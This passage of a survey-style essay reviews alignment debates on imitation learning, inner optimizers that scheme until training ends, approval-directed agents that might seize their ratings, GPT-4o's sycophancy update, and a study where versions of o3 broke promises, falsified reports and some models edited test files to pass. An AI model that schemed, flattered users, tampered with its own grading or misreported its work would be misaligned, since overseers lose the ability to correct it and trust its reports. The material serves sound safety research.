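2. Compare their predictions and look for cases where they differ sharply.
3. In those cases, ask a real person and see who was right.
4. Remove the predictors that were wrong, and keep enough testing in reserve to catch one that behaves well for a long time before it starts to cheat.

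Running a million predictors instead of one makes the system about a million times slower, which both men considered unacceptable. Yudkowsky estimated that it would also need a huge number of human examples.

In his example, a large organisation of simulated people sends a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor can corrupt the final result by tampering with a billion of them, or one in a million. To give the false messages some probability, it has to take a millionth of the probability away from everything else. So whenever the developers check a message against a real person, the dishonest predictor will have given the person's true answer a probability only a millionth lower than the honest one did. After n checks, the odds have shifted against it by a factor of

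(1 − 10⁻⁶)⁻ⁿ ≈ e^(n/1,000,000).

A million checks make the odds only about 2.7 to 1. Since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, it takes about seven million checks to reach 1,000 to 1. (This is the same arithmetic as for the rare hidden messages in cat pictures, with a much rarer fault.)

Yudkowsky then doubled the figure, because some dishonest predictors will get lucky. Suppose there are ten unpredictable yes-or-no choices, and each of a million predictors puts all its probability on one possible sequence of answers. If the predictors are spread evenly over the sequences, about a thousand will be right, and each of those will gain a lead of about 1,000 to 1 over an honest predictor that gave each choice a probability of one half. Cancelling that lead and then putting the honest predictor ahead by 1,000 to 1 takes a factor of a million, or about 14 million checks. Each check is a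 person thinking for a day, so the total is about 38,000 years. Yudkowsky suspected, but wasn't sure, that the developers would need this many checks for every bad predictor they wanted to remove.

The scheme was supposed to avoid such waste by checking only where predictors disagree. But a 100-character message using 30 symbols has more than 10¹⁴⁷ possible versions, so nobody can compare two predictors' probabilities for all of them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might be missing a mathematical trick. In a later edit, he wrote that he perhaps saw how to do it with fewer samples by using adversarial training, though he didn't think this would work for imperfect imitations.

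Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a constant number of samples would be enough for each bad predictor. He called this a tricky maths problem, but not very frightening compared with the others they faced. He did not give the method in the exchange, so Yudkowsky's calculation remains an estimate for the simple version of the scheme.

But Christiano had lost confidence in the scheme for other reasons. He said he had offered it only as one possible answer when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could solve the problem. He had hoped to avoid the slowdown by having one model represent the whole ensemble implicitly, but had since become "quite pessimistic" about training such a model, partly because even a million predictors would probably not be enough. By 2018 he was more hopeful about verification and methods for looking inside a model. This change made sense because a predictor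 that cheats once in a million messages is hard to detect from its behaviour.

### Learning to plan before learning restraint

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, put the worry about half-accurate predictors more simply in January 2019. A system might first learn that people plan, and only later learn how they restrain themselves. "Get the client's tax bill down" is a shorter description than "get the client's tax bill down as an accountant would", which includes limits such as not bribing the inspector and stopping work at the end of the day. A learner that favours short descriptions might settle on the first and then pursue that goal far more ruthlessly than any accountant.

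A commenter asked which proposals this threatened, since Christiano's latest plan called for imitating only small pieces of human behaviour, which a system might learn exactly. The commenter then conceded that the problem would return in later rounds, when each new AI has to imitate a whole combination of people and machines. The remedy was again to have an overseer look inside the imitator during training.

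Krueger replied that he wasn't only talking about imitation of people. Many researchers feel that supervised learning is safe because it has no built-in incentive to influence the world. He saw some truth in this but warned that such a system might still behave as if it wanted to influence the world, depending on its task and the details of its training.

Both sides of this appear in the discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*. The post's case is that the model that predicts hard data best will probably be a consequentialist, because consequentialist reasoning works in so many different domains, and training on very hard problems strongly favours whatever is general. A critic answered with a formula for what training really optimises:

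L_m(μ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P_m [L(μ(y), x)].

Here m is the predictor now in use, P_m is the distribution of cases that arise while it is in use, and μ is a candidate to replace it. For each case, μ predicts x from y, and L measures its error. The cases depend on m but not on the candidate being scored. For example, a traffic predictor might make the roads easier to predict by issuing forecasts that frighten drivers into staying at home. A candidate that would do this gets no credit for it, because the developers score it on days when drivers heard m's forecasts.

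This is a good reason to expect that one round of training won't reward a predictor for manipulating the world. It is less reassuring when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data that earlier versions influenced and keep the versions that do best in use. This outer loop can favour manipulation even if no single round does, and Krueger mentioned such loops among the details that matter.

### Predicting people, or thinking like them

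Language models made the question practical. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that predicting human text can take far more intelligence than writing it. Someone who writes "2,021 = 43 × 47" can choose the two primes first and multiply them. A predictor that sees the text from left to right has to factor 2,021 to get the next part right, and with large enough primes nobody can do that. Similarly, people make mistakes without effort, but predicting a particular mistake requires a good understanding of the person making it. Yudkowsky compared the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

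He concluded that GPTs, the family of models behind ChatGPT, have a harder task than being human, and that it would be surprising if they thought as humans do. If he is right, any planning inside a very good predictor will not be like human planning.

Christiano agreed that such models are predictors and that in the limit they would think in very unhuman ways and be much smarter than people. But he asked whether a model's most useful thinking is the thinking it does to work out what a person would say, or the thinking it produces by predicting a person's words. A model can predict how a news story will turn out, or it can predict the words of a person thinking the story through step by step. If the second way gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. He expected AI to transform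 the world well before it reached the limit Yudkowsky described, so which kind of thinking would matter more was an empirical question.

This matters for safety because an overseer can inspect a plan that a model writes out in human steps much more easily than one worked out inside the network before the first word. The success of reasoning models suggests that much useful thinking can happen in written steps. But those models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their steps are no longer simply what a person would have written.

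Christiano also doubted that we can infer much about a system from the difficulty of a task it performs imperfectly. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is enormously hard, but a player can win a third of the time by choosing at random. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, added that human brains also predict sensory input, a task that is equally unlimited in principle. In his view, people and GPTs differ in their data, their architecture and how they use limited resources.

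Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that at the levels where an AI is a predictor of the next word, a person is a predictor of the next sensation. People have goals, so being a predictor doesn't rule out having them. But this doesn't show that prediction creates goals, because evolution gave people hunger and fear as well as the ability to predict.

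In the LessWrong comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky explained that he was answering the narrow claim that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the text. His argument works against that claim, but it doesn't show that a predictor will have a goal of its own. One critic argued that a model that wrote text to manipulate people and take over the world would be making a prediction error, since none of the human sources would have written that text. Someone replied that this assumes training produces what the developers intended, which is the point in dispute.

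### Cohen and Hutter's defence

The critic's point is close to Cohen and Hutter's main argument, that causing human extinction would be very poor imitation. In their November 2025 article in *AI Magazine*, they add that training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people. They consider this a safe target, so they argue that anyone who predicts disaster should have to justify every step. They then examine six arguments for disaster, including Christiano's about beings in other universes.

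They trace the 2016 argument to a post Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. In reply, they accept that a predictor may contain a planner that chooses what to think about, but they doubt that this planner would ever consider taking over the world. Its choices affect a calculation that ends when the prediction comes out, and it has never seen them affect anything else, so the simplest model of its situation covers only the calculation. The planner could know a great deal about Earth, as it must to predict people, and still have no notion that its choices could change anything there. A model that included such effects would be more complicated without improving any prediction.

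This is convincing for a sealed predictor that runs once and stops. But if a system can search the web or run experiments before it settles on a prediction, its choices have outside effects during the calculation, and the planner can learn about them. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent this when he said an untrusted predictor must not choose its own questions. Training data that describe the predictor itself are also a problem. The predictor then needs a model of its own workings as part of its model of the world, and some alignment researchers have argued that the simplest solution is to use the same machinery for both. The idea "this computer's output is my output" might then reduce complexity instead of adding it.

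Yudkowsky had also argued, in a short January 2023 post, that anything able to simulate a human reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. Suppose a predictor simulates someone planning to manufacture computers, and some part of it works out which emails to send. No computers get made unless something sends the emails. The planning part is choosing among the simulated person's options to achieve that person's goal, and nobody has explained why it would start pursuing a goal of its own.

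That answers the claim that the ability alone is dangerous. It is a weaker answer when developers connect the output to a real email account, as they do with AI agents. The system then carries out the plans, and the outcome depends on whether the predictor has attributed the right goal to the person, which was Taylor's original worry.

One reply to Krueger is that no human has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world to make sure of it. Even someone who agonises over a paper for hours behaves very differently from a system that plans without limit, and a learner capable of conquering the world should be able to distinguish the two. The similarity between the descriptions "do X" and "do X as a person would" doesn't support Krueger's argument, because training selects explanations by how well they fit the data. If a small change would improve the fit, an advanced learner will probably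 make it.

This answers the most extreme version of Krueger's argument. But a small change improves the fit only if the data contain a case where the change makes a difference. If every brief in the engineer's records had an inspector who caught unsafe bridges, then "build a safe bridge" and "build a bridge that passes inspection" fit the records equally well, and training does not favor the right one. The resulting error could kill people without threatening humanity's survival, so a safe imitator has to meet a higher standard than ruling out extinction, which is all Cohen and Hutter set out to do.

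The last argument develops Taylor's extreme example. Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training might produce an inner optimizer, a part of the network that pursues a goal nobody chose. If it understood that it was in training, it could predict accurately until training ended, so that the developers would leave it alone, and then pursue its own goal. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples involve reinforcement learning. They also doubt that a part of an imitator would form such beliefs about itself, since it only needs to influence the calculation it is in.

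Their more original objection is that training would gradually remove the schemer. Some part of the network has to compute what a person would do, and the schemer only approves the result, which adds nothing to the prediction. Each round of training adjusts the network's numbers to improve its predictions, and nothing in that process favors keeping machinery that always gives the same answer. The schemer can't prevent this, because it can only approve the prediction or spoil it, and spoiling it leads to more correction.

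The objection is strongest if the planner does nothing but scheme. In the 2016 argument, however, the planner also improves predictions by deciding what to think about, so training can't remove it without making them worse. Cohen and Hutter consider the case where the same parameters are used for both prediction and scheming. They expect training to keep the useful part and gradually lose the part that decides whether to cooperate, much as a network that names both painters and composers would forget the composers if it were then trained only on pictures. How fast this would happen is unclear, and they admit that their argument is "not a knockdown" and depends on the network's design.

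### Ability without an aim

Chess offers some recent evidence about networks trained only to predict people. Maia-2, the network from the previous section, is a small-scale example of Yudkowsky's actress because it detects threats even when it predicts that a beginner will miss them. But nothing in those experiments suggests that it was trying to win. The last step of training determined what its hidden ability was used for.

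This fits Cohen and Hutter's distinction between being able to plan and having something to plan for. The evidence is modest because the researchers were testing what the network knew about chess, not looking for goals. Maia-2 is also far too simple to form a view of its own situation, which the schemer in Hubinger's argument would need to do. But a little retraining turned its hidden knowledge into much stronger play, so anyone who keeps a powerful predictor because it is harmless has to worry about what the next developer will train it to do.

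The leading language models can't settle the question, because their developers go on to train them for reward. If one of them pursues a goal against its users' wishes, the goal may have come from that later training. A fair test would use a model trained only to predict text, but its output would still be hard to interpret. Such a model can portray a schemer convincingly on request because people have written about schemers. Stronger evidence would be a pattern of mistakes that favoured the same outcome in many unrelated contexts. But a planner that waited for an opportunity to act, like the one in Taylor's extreme example, would leave no such pattern until it acted.

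## Do mistakes in predicting approval lead to disaster?

Christiano thought an act-based agent could misunderstand its user quite badly and still be safe. In a post on such agents, preserved on Arbital, he wrote that it takes only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that killing the user is not something the user would do, approve of or want. He described a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviour around the right interpretation of a person's preferences. In his view, an agent anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and won't manipulate them. The user can then go on correcting it, and in the long run all such agents converge.

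Christiano's 2014 post made a similar case about careless overseers. If Hugh is apathetic and rates Arthur's proposals superficially, Arthur's work becomes half-hearted, but he doesn't turn against Hugh. In the copy on Arbital, Christiano adds that Hugh would quickly notice the mistake unless he deliberately approved of actions that hid it. His follow-up on Arbital discusses Yudkowsky's example of an AI that considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything in it. Christiano replies that the AI doesn't need to be a genius to predict that the user won't approve.

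Christiano reported an objection from Yudkowsky beneath the post on act-based agents. A predictor might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but be slightly wrong about what they value or how they weigh evidence. It might then predict approval for a plan that kills the user, because the plan scores highest by the standard it has learned. Christiano was "not impressed", because a human would find this prediction comically bad. He thought the danger depended entirely on how hard it is for an AI to notice that such a prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He acknowledged that people may find this easy only because they are predicting other people.

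### The genie and the pseudo-genie

The two men argued about this at length in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article about AI that carries out orders of limited scope. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a system a genie. A genie asks its users for orders, describes its plans so they can check them, and leaves them to decide what is good in the long run. Bostrom contrasted it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals by itself.

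Yudkowsky thought a genie was probably much easier to build safely, because it needs to predict much less about people. A cautious genie can make someone a burrito without knowing what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It only has to avoid unnecessary side effects and report any large ones it expects. Christiano doubted that this was easier, because he didn't see how a genie could avoid harm without predicting what its user would call harm.

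He also thought the genie would be hopelessly uncompetitive, because it needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision. That person may need help from other genies, which need people for their own decisions. If each decision leads to three more, people must make 3⁵ = 243 decisions five levels down.

Christiano therefore suggested a pseudo-genie. Whenever the original genie would consult a person, the pseudo-genie does so only with some small probability. The rest of the time it predicts the answer and behaves as if the person had given it. He made two claims about this design:

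- The weak claim is that the pseudo-genie won't fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would also have failed catastrophically.
- The strong claim is that, if the person behaves sensibly, the prediction would have to be *obviously and badly* wrong, unless the original genie is at fault.

(Arbital's copy of the thread is unsigned, but the speakers alternate, starting with Christiano. A signed reply confirms which of them is Yudkowsky.)

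The weak claim is close to a tautology, since a pseudo-genie that predicts every answer correctly does what the genie would have done. Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the claim with reservations in that reply, dated 31 December. One was that a person whom the pseudo-genie consults in round 100 has not lived through the first 99 and may answer differently from someone who has. More importantly, he doubted that the genies people would want to build would reliably predict their users at the most critical moments.

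Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether a pseudo-genie would predict its user giving instructions that lead to the user's own death, and Yudkowsky answered "Yes!" He agreed that an early genie's dangerous errors would be unlike any that a sophisticated person makes about another person. His worry about later genies was that nobody had shown that an approval-based design would kill its user only if it made a factual error. He said that a design with that property would in principle solve the whole problem of safe AI. A note at the top of his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* rejects the idea that he or MIRI ever expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human values. It describes getting a superintelligence to want the right things as the harder problem.

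Christiano replied that he was assuming much less than Yudkowsky supposed. He assumed a genie that was already safe with a person involved, and argued only that good predictions could replace most of that involvement. He called this "like one step of ten" in his approach. He also excluded from the strong claim the case where a system believes it is in a simulation in which an enemy is about to replace the user, and so makes predictions that look absurd to everyone else.

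Christiano has turned out to be right about what a crude predictor can learn. Any widely used language model can predict that its user would not approve of being killed, and models could do this when they were still far too weak to threaten anyone. But this is an ordinary fact that appears throughout human writing, and Yudkowsky was more concerned about judgments that a predictor can't infer from the cases it has seen.

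### Ten barrels

To show how this could happen, Yudkowsky imagined a person and an AI going along a row of ten barrels that only the person can look inside. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls. The AI predicts "red", and the person shouts that red is nothing like white.

The person finds this mistake ridiculous, but it was a reasonable guess from the evidence the AI had. The strong claim is therefore less comforting than it sounds, because a prediction can be obviously wrong to the user but not to the AI. The barrels stand for philosophical questions, such as how to respond to blackmail, on which two equally intelligent reasoners might permanently disagree. A person's answers to nine such questions may not reveal their answer to the tenth. Yudkowsky thought people should stay involved for exactly this reason.

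An AI in this position can at least recognise that it is guessing. By a standard rule, after n barrels of red balls, the chance that the next barrel also holds red balls is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine barrels that is 10/11, which leaves a 9% chance of a fatal mistake and gives the AI a very good reason to ask. After 10,000 red barrels, though, the chance of another colour is about one in 10,000 by the same rule, and an AI that is trying to save its user's time will probably have stopped asking.

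Killing the user doesn't seem much like the contents of the tenth barrel, since people's attitude to being killed is obvious. Yudkowsky's example fits Christiano's subtler cases better, such as people gradually losing control of the machines they have built. Christiano asked whether these cases were really much harder to recognise than death, and the example gives a reason to think they might be.

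### A warning given once in a hundred rounds

Yudkowsky was more worried about small errors that add up. Suppose a person gives some vital warning in about one of every 100 rounds of orders. In any single round he probably won't give it, so a predictor that always chooses the most likely response will never give the warning, even though its prediction is right about 99% of the time.

A predictor that samples does better. If it gives the warning with a probability of 1% in each round, the chance of at least one warning in 100 rounds is

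1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Over 300 rounds, the chance is about 95%. The low-temperature setting made the chess imitators stronger than their teachers by removing rare blunders, so it would also remove rare warnings.

Whether 63% is good enough depends on how the person gives his warnings. If they are random and independent, he also has a 37% chance of giving none in 100 rounds, and the original genie is as unsafe as its copy. But suppose he keeps track of when he last gave the warning, so that he always gives it exactly once, at an unpredictable point. An accurate predictor would then have to keep track too. If 99 rounds pass without a warning, he is certain to give it in the last one, and even a predictor that always picks the most likely response will give it then, though perhaps too late.

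Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that leaving the warning out of round 100 is a large prediction error, not a small one. He answered that a system with only partial knowledge of people might well make that error. There may also be no final round, just a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds.

The pseudo-genie's occasional calls to the real person don't help much here. If it calls him in 1% of rounds and he gives the warning in 1% of those, the warning comes about once in 10,000 rounds. Christiano also thought a classifier could pick out instructions with even a 1% chance of provoking a vigorous objection. Such a classifier would catch this case, but it would flag every round, so the person would have to answer as often as with the original genie.

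Yudkowsky suspected that he and Christiano disagreed at a more basic level. He compared building a superhuman AI to building a space shuttle that blows up if one O-ring is at the wrong temperature, and thought Christiano didn't share his sense that minor flaws add up to "automatic death". Christiano agreed that he was more optimistic, but thought most of their practical disagreements came from different approaches to research.

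### Mistakes that a search will find

All these errors are ordinary mistakes in predicting a person. In a comment on the act-based post, Ryan Carey pointed out that choosing the highest-rated action creates a different problem. He agreed that actions close to what people do might be good enough if the system samples from them. If it optimises instead, it will tend to pick the action it overrates most. That action may be one that nobody thought of, or an extreme version of something that is harmless in moderation.

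Suppose the taxi owner's AI can choose among a million plans for painting his cars pink. It predicts his ratings perfectly except for one plan, which fills the garage with poisonous fumes. He would rate that plan 0, but the AI predicts 0.99. The best of the other plans gets 0.95.

| How the AI chooses | Chance of the poisonous plan |
|---|---|
| At random from all the plans | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| At random from the top-rated 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
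| The highest predicted rating | certain |

The predictor is equally accurate in all three cases. Carey mentioned the middle method, quantilizing, as a way to avoid the problem. It limits how much the search can magnify a rare error, to a factor of 100 here, but gives up most of the benefit of finding the best plan.

A better predictor would correct the 0.99, but Yudkowsky's version of the objection applies even if the prediction is accurate, because the person can be wrong. Suppose the owner really would give the poisonous plan 0.99, because its description is attractive and doesn't make him think of fumes. An AI searching for plans he would approve of will find this one too, and the more accurately it predicts him, the more reliably it will find such plans. Yudkowsky thought any approval-directed design would look for cases where the overseer would approve of "something extreme by mistake".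 He expected Christiano to propose another layer to prevent this, and the two of them to keep arguing without either convincing the other.

This objection applies much less to the pseudo-genie, which predicts what order a person would give and has no reason to search for the one they would rate highest. Christiano conceded that a person choosing among orders does some searching, but he didn't think this made the predictor's job much harder. He also agreed that his classifier might fail if something optimised plans to get past it, but said that nothing should ever be optimising plans that way.

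For approval-directed agents, he had acknowledged in 2014 that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. His remedy was for Hugh's approval to govern the agent's internal steps as well, so that it would never set out to look for such actions. (What this costs in ability is a matter for the next section.)

### Would an approval-seeker seize its ratings?

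A sufficiently capable search might also find ways to change the overseer. In the comments on the 2014 post, a reader challenged Christiano's statement that Arthur would "make no effort to manipulate" Hugh's judgments. The reader was discussing the version of Arthur that learns only from ratings Hugh has entered, and compared it to AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that chooses actions to maximise its reward. Arthur might learn that the best action is to take over the terminal where Hugh enters his ratings and give himself full marks. Or he might show Hugh an argument that would convert Hugh to alien values and make him approve of everything Arthur did.

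Christiano replied that an action determines what Hugh rates and may also change the standard by which he rates every action. AIXI counts both effects when choosing an action, but Arthur compares actions by a single standard. Suppose action X would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, and Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. If Y would normally get 0.6, X gets 0.5 before the increase and 0.7 after it. A reward-maximiser prefers the 0.7 it would get for X to the 0.6 it would get for Y. Arthur chooses Y, because Y gets a higher rating than X by either standard. Arthur's comparison depends on Hugh also rating actions that Arthur doesn't take.

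The reader pressed the case of the corrupting argument, and Christiano set out the four ratings that matter. With some illustrative numbers, they are:

| | Rating by the normal Hugh | Rating by the hacked Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hack Hugh | 0 | 1 |

AIXI compares the 0.9 it would get for doing nothing with the 1 it would get for hacking, and hacks. Arthur first estimates the probability p that he will hack Hugh. Doing nothing then has an expected rating of 0.9(1 − p), and hacking has p, so Arthur hacks only if p is greater than about 0.47. (Christiano's comment has the two probabilities the wrong way round in the formula, but his conclusion is the one that follows from the corrected version.)

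Arthur's expectation is therefore self-fulfilling, since he will either hack Hugh or leave him alone, whichever he expects to do. Christiano admitted that it was hard to know which would happen, but he thought this was still better than AIXI, which hacks unless it can get the maximum reward another way.

He relied more on two other protections. Hugh can rate each action as he would if the agent had not taken it, which removes the hacked column from the table and leaves a choice between 0.9 and 0. Developers can also make each action so small that no single one contains a whole plan for seizing control. An agent that chooses one small movement at a time cannot choose the action the reader had worried about, in which it cuts off the terminal at once and then takes as long as it needs to gain access. If Hugh rates whole plans instead, the danger returns, but he can watch the agent carry out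 the plan and stop it.

Christiano agreed that learning from examples was by far the weakest version of his idea, though a year later he preferred to train on human judgments. Training this way gives the system an incentive to distort those judgments, and he acknowledged at the time that some safety researchers considered this a "deal-breaker".

### Flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal to the reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

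In its early assessment, the company said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. It thought the user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not report an experiment that separated the effect of this feedback from that of the other changes. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

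If the buttons were part of the cause, the model correctly judged what people would approve of. Users in a small trial liked the updated model, and the results of OpenAI's automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. This is a mild form of the problem that Carey and Yudkowsky described, in which training finds the answers that people rate too highly. Users also read an answer before they click a button, so the answer has a chance to influence them before they rate it. Their rating corresponds to the hacked Hugh's rating of hacking in the 2014 table.

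The aftermath was closer to Christiano's prediction. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw a problem by Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday. The model did nothing to prevent this. But the problem was easy to see once enough people were using the model, and a flaw that users never came to dislike would not have been noticed this way.

### Pleasing the grader

A year later, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, asked more generally whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue whatever its grader rewards (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). The grader in their study is an automated process that scores the model's output, such as a program that tests code the model has written.

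A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to help its user, as long as the grader rewards helping. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. Telling a model what the grader prefers is unreliable, because the model may recognise a test or disbelieve the claim. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents that described the grader's supposed preferences but never showed an AI acting on them.

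Changing one belief would not have been enough either, because a model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and starts to use it may have inferred that users like that style too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader wanted one thing and the users or OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. Comparing how the two copies behaved showed whose preferences the model followed.

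They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports results on 14 sets of coding tasks involving harmless choices, such as between single and double quotation marks. On average, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The change was much smaller when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders.

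The researchers then tried a choice that mattered more. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of runs in which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task changed its behavior little. The opposite belief made it much more honest. A second test, of whether the model would falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

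To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified whom each copy had been trained to please, though the copy trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with rewards for passing tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. For one choice of coding style, the average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. The increase was smaller in the other model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points in the ordinary version to 15 in the version that cheated.

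Editing the test files is a small, literal case of an agent taking control of its own ratings, as the reader feared in 2014. The agent needed only access to the files and a reward for passing, not superhuman planning.

This evidence is limited because the trend comes from one training run of one family of models, on short programming tasks, and none of the graders was a person. The training on invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. A sudden improvement in the later version's ability to absorb the documents could also have produced a trend, but the researchers checked for this and didn't think it explained the results. In the LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, someone replying on the researchers' behalf said that the method could also be used to study flattery, but that they had not tried this.

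### Training for approval and acting on it

Developers train models on ratings, which is different from what Christiano first proposed:

| | The 2014 rule | Training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rating | What Hugh would say after long thought | A click, a quick comparison or an automated test |
| Actions that get a rating | All the available ones | Mostly those the model tries |
| How the system chooses | It works out Hugh's expected rating | By whatever habits earned high scores |
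| When nobody is rating | Hugh's hypothetical rating still applies | It depends on what the model learned |

OpenAI's users gave quick approval that many people would have withheld after thinking about it. Under the 2014 rule, the model should have predicted the more considered judgment. The late version of o3 had a similar fault, since it acted on what an automated process would reward even when it had learned that its developers wanted the opposite. In one transcript the researchers selected, it wrote that OpenAI's leaders regarded any broken commitment as a serious failure, but that the grader would probably want the task finished, and it broke its promise.

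These results are good evidence against the assumption that training on ratings produces an agent guided by its overseer's real approval. They are much weaker evidence against the 2014 rule, which nobody has implemented in a capable system. In one respect they support Christiano, who had come to believe that ordinary training could probably produce approval-directed agents. The late version of o3 behaves somewhat like one, with the grader in Hugh's place. When it believed the grader valued honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time.

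The resemblance may not last when nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. The second kind would have no reason to behave well once the grader had no power over it. Christiano's rule avoids this problem only if developers can build a system that really follows it, and the evidence so far suggests that rewarding approved behaviour is not enough to produce one.

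Christiano argued that an agent with a rough idea of its user's wishes would do roughly the right thing. The results also count against this argument as a complete defence, because it assumes that the agent acts on those wishes. The late version of o3 could learn what its developers wanted and still act on something else, so better predictions would not have helped.

In another Arbital thread, Christiano had suggested that which parts of human judgment an AI would find hard to learn was an empirical question. Yudkowsky worried that it might not be answered before the critical stage. Christiano could say that more predictive power would fix any simple systems that went wrong, and Yudkowsky could discount good results because the tests were too much like the training. The o3 results bear on Christiano's reply, because the model's tendency to side with the grader grew as its training continued.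 Nobody has yet shown whether the same happens when the grader is a person with plenty of time to think.

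## Can an agent held to its overseer's approval keep up with one trained on results?

An AI that imitates people is limited by what they can do. An approval-directed agent may exceed its overseer's skill, because people can recognise good work that they could not have produced themselves, but it is still limited by what the overseer can judge. An AI trained on results doesn't have this limit, because training rewards whatever works, whether or not anyone understood it beforehand.

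Suppose that chilling the tomato plants in a greenhouse for two hours before dawn would raise the crop by 8%, for reasons nobody can explain. An AI that runs the greenhouse and is rewarded for the weight of the crop will discover this by trial and error and keep doing it. An approval-directed agent might notice the same pattern, but it would leave the heating on because the grower would think the cold was dangerous. If this happens often enough, growers will buy the AI rewarded for crop weight.

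### Approving whatever works

The grower could look at the records, see that chilled plants do better, and approve. A commenter suggested this remedy to Christiano while discussing informed oversight, his plan for helping the overseer understand the agent's reasoning.

Christiano replied that if the overseer accepts "it worked" as a reason, the agent may again know something she doesn't, for example that the action only looked good because the cold makes the scales read high. Having the records would not give her the agent's knowledge either, because training adjusts the agent to fit patterns in all its past data, and she may be unable to find those patterns by studying the data herself.

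His own example was an AI that protects its owner from attack and earns a high reward whenever the owner appears not to have been attacked. The AI searches for actions that will lead the owner to conclude that he is safe, such as disabling whatever would have alerted him to an attack.

Christiano thought that "stuff like X has had good consequences in the past" was too important a kind of reasoning to leave out. If the overseer refuses to use it, her agent won't be competitive, but if she does use it, she may approve of actions that only appeared to work because they distorted her measurements. He said that approval-directed agents are not competitive unless someone solves this problem.

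The commenter objected that people run the same risk when they make their own decisions. Someone with an unreliable detector of network attacks might try several defences, find one that happens to stop the detector from registering attacks, and use it everywhere. This can happen, but a person who tries five defences is unlikely to find one like this, while a training process that tries millions probably will. Christiano had already made an exception for people who run very powerful searches, which he found frightening for the same reason.

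What he wanted was an overseer who knows every particular thing the agent knows. The grower would then learn about the scales, or learn why the cold helps. (Whether AI assistants can raise an overseer to that level is a matter for the next section.)

### Would safe agents lose the competition?

Wei Dai had raised the competitive problem earlier, in a comment thread beneath an essay by Yudkowsky about tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. The thread probably dates from 2015 or later, because it uses the term "act-based agents". Christiano asked whether people needed to solve such philosophical puzzles before building powerful AI. He thought act-based agents would make this unnecessary.

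Dai agreed that act-based agents seemed to require solving fewer philosophical problems. He worried mainly that they would have to compete with fully autonomous AI, including act-based agents that had become autonomous through their owners' carelessness. He expected their dependence on people to make them significantly weaker in at least one crucial area, such as speed, creativity, warfare, cooperation, self-improvement or space travel. Even if the agents proved safe, he was not optimistic that their side would win in the long run.

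This is a demanding standard, because an act-based agent could match its rivals almost everywhere and still lose through a single weakness. In war, for example, a side whose machines wait for a commander's judgment may lose battles to a side whose machines don't, even if the machines are otherwise equally good.

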